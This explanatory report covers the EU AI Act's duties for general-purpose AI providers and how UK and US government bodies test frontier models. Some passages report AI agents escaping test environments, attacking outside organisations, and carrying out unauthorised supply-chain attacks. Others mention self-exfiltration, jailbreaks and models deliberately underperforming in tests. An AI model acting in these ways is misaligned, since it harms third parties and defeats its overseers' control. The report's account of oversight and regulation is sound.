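# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and the US and UK government bodies that test frontier AI

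## What it means to evaluate a frontier model, and who does it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent, which means using tools such as a web browser to carry out a long task in many steps on its own. The European Union's AI Act calls a model with this range of abilities a general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model. The Act calls the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market the provider, though elsewhere it is usually called the developer.

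Some of the abilities that make these models useful could also help a person break into a computer network or work on a biological weapon. Governments therefore want to know how strong those abilities are, preferably before the public gets the model. The EU places legal duties on providers, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), government bodies whose access to models has rested mainly on agreements with developers. Companies and non-profits also test models.

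Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do or what it tends to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives a narrower definition for the tests that matter most to governments. It defines them as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for instance by making it easier to develop weapons or advanced cyber threats.

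### Why test the model apart from its products

A developer may build a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer-service agent on one model, and other companies may build hundreds more products on it. Each product adds its own instructions, tools and filters. The underlying ability comes from the model, so it is present in every product, and a filter in one does not restrict it in the others.

This is why testers ask for more than the finished product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists what an outside evaluator needs: the version the public will get, a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. The tester can then measure how much risk the model could pose without safeguards and judge whether the safeguards are enough.

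A good evaluation result for a model doesn't show that every product built on it will behave well. A clinic's booking assistant, for example, can give bad advice because the clinic wrote poor instructions or connected it to the wrong records. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* warns companies that might treat government testing as approval that whoever deploys an AI service is still responsible for how it behaves.

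### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one set of questions in chemistry and another in biology. Human experts, with doctorates or equivalent experience, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In December 2025, AISI reported that frontier models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. When answers are open-ended, a second language model grades them against a rubric written by experts, and AISI checks this grader against human graders. Benchmarks test a lot quickly, but they do not closely resemble real use, and AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

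A simulated multi-step task comes closer to real use. In cybersecurity the simplest form is "capture the flag", where an agent must find text that the tester hid in a computer system. Longer versions use a mock network, which the agent must complete many linked steps to get through. In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran seven language models through two such networks. Later that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations from start to finish. Testers can also score partial progress, which shows how close a failing model is to success.

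Uplift studies, unlike either of these, involve human users. They measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. In February 2026, for example, AISI published a pilot study with the British government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks. To study dangerous knowledge, researchers might give one group a model and another only an internet search engine, then have both attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Such studies are slow, and no tester can run one for every risk, but they provide the most direct evidence of whether a model's knowledge improves what a person can do. CAISI has published draft guidance on how to run them, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

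Safeguard tests check whether a determined user can get past a model's protections. The tester looks for a "jailbreak", an input that draws out an answer the model should refuse. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. Such a result shows that safeguards can be bypassed, but not how dangerous the model's answers would be.

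The last kind concerns the model's tendencies, meaning what it does when it could act in several ways. RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI released in June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in text and speech. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Tendency differs from ability, since a model may be able to mount an attack but almost never do so unprompted.

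More thorough tests take longer, so in 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to run its tests in sequence. Automated tests would come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results would lead to another one to two weeks of work by hand, including some "red teaming", in which experts probe the model for weaknesses. A large jump in capability would lead to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, over several weeks. AISI called the plan a work in progress and did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would catch.

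### Elicitation, or why two testers get different scores

A model's score depends partly on how much effort the tester puts into drawing out its full ability. This effort is called elicitation. The tester can rewrite the prompt, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, or build "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. A tester who does all of this will usually get a higher score than one who types in the question and records the first reply.

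A model's measured success also depends on the choice of statistic. The UK AI Security Institute's main figure in its pre-release tests is the pass rate, which its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts ("Pass@k"). Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of success is 10% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without penalty, and the one-attempt figure to someone who needs the right answer straight away.

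Computing budget has become one of the biggest reasons test results differ. Testers normally limit the steps an agent may take, the text it may process, or the time or money it may use. Until recently, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in work with the private evaluator Irregular, a bigger budget rarely changed the result, because many models got stuck early and stayed stuck. But when AISI later tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with varying budgets, success rates rose by up to 25 percent with more computing, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gained disproportionately. Comparing old and new models on the same small budget can therefore understate progress, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changes how fast frontier models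 appear to improve.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a tester tunes the prompts on the same tasks used in the final test, the score partly reflects that tuning. The standard remedy is to tune the prompts on one set of tasks and score the model on another.

How much elicitation is enough depends on who the tester thinks might use the model to cause harm. To assess harm by a novice, the tester should use prompts like those a novice would write. The tester has to try much harder to match a well-funded group, and in 2024 AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have reached the most such a group might achieve.

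### Evaluation and audit, before release and after

An audit, unlike an evaluation, checks whether an organisation did what a rule or its own policy requires. Suppose a developer has promised to test how much each new model helps with biological weapons, and to add protections if the result crosses a threshold. The evaluation measures how much the model helps, while the audit checks whether the developer ran the tests on time, showed the results to the right people, and put any required protections in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies of this sort, which an auditor could check them against.

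*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists model evaluations among the technical information an auditor might examine, along with logs, monitoring systems and code. But the result of an audit depends on how strict the developer's policy is, so a developer could pass while selling a dangerous model or fail over a harmless one. A good evaluation result does not certify that a model is safe either. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too new for that.

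Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release, which gives the developer a chance to fix problems the tester finds. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Testers are usually short of time because the release date may be close, so AISI designed its tests and drafted the format of its report before it got the model. It also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version.

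Testers also evaluate models after release, because a model's measured ability can rise even when the original model has not changed. The developer may add web search or let customers train the model further, and outsiders may find a new jailbreak or build better scaffolding. Sometimes release is also a tester's first opportunity to evaluate a model. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it as an open-weight model in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal parameters, so CAISI did not need an access agreement.

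### Who does the testing

Of the four kinds of tester, only the AI Office can compel a provider to cooperate. It supervises providers of GPAI models across the EU, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine a provider that refuses.

CAISI, which is part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, relies on developers agreeing to its requests. Its task, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the wider US system as voluntary: an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government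 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners receive them, but it does not require a license. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By contrast with the Congressional Research Service, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

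The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into CAISI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The body then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used two weeks later in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Here, CAISI refers to the body under both of its later names.

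AISI, a research institute inside the British government, also relies on developers to let it test their models voluntarily, because it can request access but not compel it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement but declined to rule out legislation. The institute changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change, but Raconteur thought its already narrow remit was becoming narrower.

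Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the company Irregular, work outside both government and the developer. Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, but private evaluators can test an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards, only if they are invited. They have no legal power of their own, although a government can hire them or give them a role in its rules.

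The bodies with the power to demand tests are not necessarily the most skilled at testing. A regulator may accept a test that does too little to draw out a model's capabilities, and a skilled institute may never get access to the model that most needs testing. People disagree about how to combine power and skill, including who should test frontier models, what power testers should have to get access, and what standard the tests should meet.

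## Which EU duties apply to which model, and from what date

The AI Office can compel a provider to cooperate only on duties that apply to that provider. Chapter V of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets these duties, which depend mostly on how much computing went into training the model and when the model first became available in the EU. Every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must have a copyright policy, and most must also document the model. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

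The Act leaves several of the boundaries vague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, add numerical thresholds and worked examples. They do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores a threshold risks enforcement action that it would have to defeat in court.

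### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and is suitable for building into a variety of products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model, but it excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping and has not yet put on the market.

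Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a stand-in that a developer can calculate. It generally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation of the total is:

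training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The 10²³ threshold is based on a recital of the Act, which gives models with at least a billion parameters as examples of generality. By the formula, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the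 Act should cover.

The test can be wrong in both directions, so the Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that generates text still isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do many different tasks well. These exceptions matter mainly to small developers who need to know whether Chapter V applies to them, because any model near the systemic-risk threshold was trained with about 100 times the 10²³ FLOP cutoff.

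### When a model carries systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission interprets this as a level that changes over time, so a model that meets it one year may fall below it the next.

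A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is unchanged in the amended text of July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments can block within three months.

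For the "cumulative" total, a provider must count the computing used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, including any samples it discarded. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. It may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model whose true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

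Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a more serious gap. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but its provider does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so a very capable model can stay under 10²⁵ FLOP. It still legally belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption. But the European Commission notes that, until it adopts further criteria, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify it. The provider of such a model can therefore have every other systemic-risk duty without having to notify the Commission.

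### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice may therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test. In it, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep a running total for as long as it develops the model, including after release.

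When it submits the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size and training data.

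The Commission will not exempt a provider that argues its safeguards have removed the risk, because it counts safeguards as part of how the provider meets its duties. AISI tests models with their safeguards switched off for a similar reason.

The duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties count from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

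The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The systemic-risk duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. If a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP and its provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, fine the provider for failing to notify, and treat the duties as having started on the day the model passed the threshold.

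### What providers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties. A provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must prepare separate information for companies that build products on the model, so that they understand the model's limits and can meet their own obligations. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

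Article 53 requires providers to record the results of evaluations but sets no standard for the evaluations. Article 55 sets one only for models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Article 55 does not require an outside body to run the tests, so a provider's own staff can run them.

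The Act does not specify the protocols either. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or show the European Commission that another method is adequate. The Commission has said that when enforcing the rules it will consider that outside evaluators are still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first.

A "serious incident" includes theft of the model's parameters and serious cyberattacks on the model or its infrastructure. The Commission explicitly includes self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control. The term also covers malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to deaths, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, to disruption of critical infrastructure, or to breaches of fundamental-rights law.

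Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's life, so one round of tests before launch is not enough. They must also run more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. In the Commission's view, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model.

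### Open-source models

Providers of open-source GPAI models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for product builders. Lawmakers reasoned that a model is already transparent if its parameters, architecture and instructions are public. But publishing a model reveals little about its training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

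Many open-weight models would not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. It accepts requirements to credit the developer, and narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk.

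The provider must not make money from access either, though it may charge for optional support. It cannot offer the model only through its own website if users have to pay or view advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally also counts as payment.

### Who counts as the provider

The rules apply to anyone who puts a GPAI model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU, as most well-known frontier developers are. This scope is set by Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Before putting a model on the EU market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, unless the model is a qualifying open-source model without systemic risk.

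A model reaches the EU market when someone there can first download it, call it through a programming interface, or use it in a chatbot or mobile app. Even if no one else has access to the model, a developer can also put it on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a service the developer sells or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research appears to fall outside the rules, however capable it is.

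Suppose a developer supplies a model only outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

Companies often train an existing model further. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it treats a change as significant if the additional training used more than a third of the original training compute. Because the number of parameters usually stays the same, this means training on more than about a third as many tokens as the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be over 5 trillion more. The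 Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it does not. For an original between those two levels, such as one that took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 1.4 × 10²⁴ if the modifier knows the figure and 3.3 × 10²², about 42 times lower, if it does not. Developers who publish their training compute therefore remove some of their customers' legal risk.

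A company that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold has to document only its changes and the training data it used for them. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with all of Article 55.

### The timetable

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general application date, with some exceptions, according to the EU's official consolidated text as copied in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. One exception is Chapter V, which contains the duties for GPAI providers and applied from 2 August 2025. The article on fines for those providers and the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models follow the general date, so nobody could enforce the duties during the first year.

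| Date | What happened or happens | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Everything |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and bans on certain practices begin | AI systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models released from this date; the Commission can designate models | GPAI models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | Mainly AI systems |
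| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information and access, order measures and impose fines | GPAI models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 | GPAI models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses | AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products | AI systems |

During the year without enforcement, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now use its formal powers, but it still prefers to start with these talks.

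Providers who on 2 August 2025 were already training a systemic-risk model, or planning to, and meant to release it later had two weeks from that date to notify the European Commission. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 it would fine providers who were not fully compliant on that day. A provider that ignored its duties for eleven months and then complied fully before that date would seem to be safe from a fine.

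Article 111(3) gives providers of models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply. The Commission does not expect these providers to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where this is impossible for past actions, where records of the training data are missing, or where recovering those records would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the training summary.

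### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), simplifies parts of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over GPAI providers began. News that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could easily mislead a model provider, because the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are products with sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants, or AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards for these systems and the national authorities that were to supervise them were behind schedule.

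The Omnibus did not amend the GPAI rules in Articles 51 to 55, the August 2025 start of Chapter V, or the 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm WSGR told its clients the same on 3 August 2026. A company that trains a GPAI model and sells a recruitment tool built on it must therefore meet the model duties now, but has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules for the tool.

Two changes affect model providers. One is that the amended Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act that gave it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The June 2026 text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The July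 2025 guidelines still describe the old power and are out of date on this point.

The other change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, or on one from elsewhere in the same corporate group. Exceptions include products covered by EU safety legislation and systems that police forces provide. A developer with its own chatbot will usually deal with the AI Office about both the chatbot and the model, but its duties for the model have not changed.

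### Three models worked through

In this hypothetical example, a company outside the EU has three language models, A, B and C. It sells access to A and B, and releases C as an open-weight model. Each model uses all its parameters for every token, so the formula applies directly.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
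| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| EU release | March 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Systemic risk presumed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duties | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 53 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Must comply by | 2 August 2027 | Release | Release; notification earlier |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | Release; notification from 2 August 2026 |

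A 30% error in any of the compute figures would not change which models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The company needs an authorised representative for all three.

Model A has the heaviest duties and the latest deadline. Its provider must have the documentation, copyright policy, training summary, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity in place by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office cannot fine the provider before then for lacking them. The guidelines' request for notification in August 2025 covered only models not yet released, so Model A's notification seems to be due by 2 August 2027 too.

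The Commission counts a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the company could keep improving A and selling the new versions under the 2027 deadline, as long as it did not start a new pre-training run. When it notifies the Commission, it might also argue that a model from early 2025 is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission would judge that by the state of the field at the time of notification.

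Model B has had the four Article 53 duties since its release in October 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. B does not have to meet Article 55 unless its capabilities match the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. Further training could change this, because another 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would bring B to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and some developers now use a lot of compute for training after the pre-training run. The company should keep track of B's total training compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold.

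Model C is open, but the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The company has therefore had every duty in Articles 53 and 55 since it released C, all enforceable from that day. Before the release, it also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that C would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which it probably learned when it planned the training run. On the Commission's reading, it should have been managing systemic risk from the start of that run. If it had still not sent the notice on 2 August 2026, it could have been fined before C was released.

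The company could try to rebut the presumption for C. If it succeeded, and if C's licence met the open-source conditions, the company would only have to keep the copyright policy and the training summary, and would no longer need a representative. A business that downloaded C and trained it further would become a provider if the further training used more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. It would then have to notify the Commission and evaluate its own version under Article 55.

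## The case for binding duties and a public supervisor

The main argument for binding duties is that a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. A developer can let a government test its model this year and refuse next year, and it has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result. A careful company also pays for tests that a careless competitor can skip, whereas a legal duty applies to both.

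In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In tests at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies are legally obliged to answer those requests, whereas a testing body without legal powers could only have asked again.

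The Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the law in similar terms, telling reporters on 11 September that it was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control.

The other half of the EU position is that a single authority should supervise providers. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the GPAI duties, and the Commission delegates the work to the AI Office. By contrast, national authorities in 27 countries enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this fragmentation slowed enforcement, and notes that critics have accused some of the authorities of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. Under the AI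 Act, a provider can't gain by setting up in the country with the most lenient regulator. But if the AI Office is slow or timid, no national authority can take over the case.

### What the Code of Practice asks for, step by step

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days a provider has to report a serious incident. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in these details. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all GPAI providers, and a chapter on safety and security for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

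Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter sets out ten commitments that cover a model from the planning of its training to the years after its release.

The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage systemic risk. In it, the provider sets out which points in development will trigger extra tests, how much risk it will accept, and who is responsible for each decision. The provider also estimates when its models will reach the next level of dangerous capability. It must have the framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and review the framework at least once a year.

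Next, the provider identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, which give the testers something specific to check.

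Evaluation starts during training, with lighter tests at the trigger points in the framework. Before release, the provider does a full assessment, which can combine question sets, simulated tasks, red teaming and uplift studies. To prevent weak elicitation, the Code requires testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would and to guard against a model that deliberately does badly in tests. It gives 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations. In some cases the Code also calls for outside evaluators. The provider combines the test results with other evidence, such as research and past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

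The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers in advance, mainly in terms of what the model can do. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model lets a person with basic laboratory training complete a step that normally requires a specialist. The provider must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some ability and users may find ways to draw out more after release. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must add protections and reassess the model, and it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

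This step is the most demanding part of the Code, but it also leaves the most to the provider, which chooses the tiers, the margin and the level of risk it will accept. The Code sets no numerical limit. The AI Office can challenge the provider's choices, but it would have to argue that they were inappropriate, which is harder than showing that a model exceeded a fixed limit.

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, the risks, the evaluations and the protections, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first. For its most capable models, a provider normally has to update the report at least every six months. The provider does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, so the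 Code doesn't create a licence. The AI Office may first read the full safety case on the day the public gets the model.

After release, the provider must watch for serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The reporting deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
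| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

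Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would damage innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

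Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act. He also said the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

The complaint about scope has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, safety margins or outside evaluators, and it requires incident reports "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. But a provider can't assess and mitigate a risk without deciding how much risk is too much, so the Act itself implies something like the acceptance step. Meta also used its freedom to choose another method.

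Meta refused to sign the Code but must still meet every duty the Act places on it. It has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, without relying on a document that both sides have already accepted. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail. A signatory may also get a smaller fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

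### From an alert to a fine

The Act gives the Commission a series of powers, most of which become more intrusive as a case goes on. A case can start with information from several sources. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. The AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

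Under Article 90, the 60-member scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a GPAI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons. An alert allows the European Commission to use its powers but doesn't oblige it to. The Commission appoints panel members for renewable terms of 24 months, with at most three nationals of any one country. Three of the people who led work on the Code's safety chapter, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, are members. The panel therefore knows the Code well, but it may not be the most detached judge of whether the Code is working.

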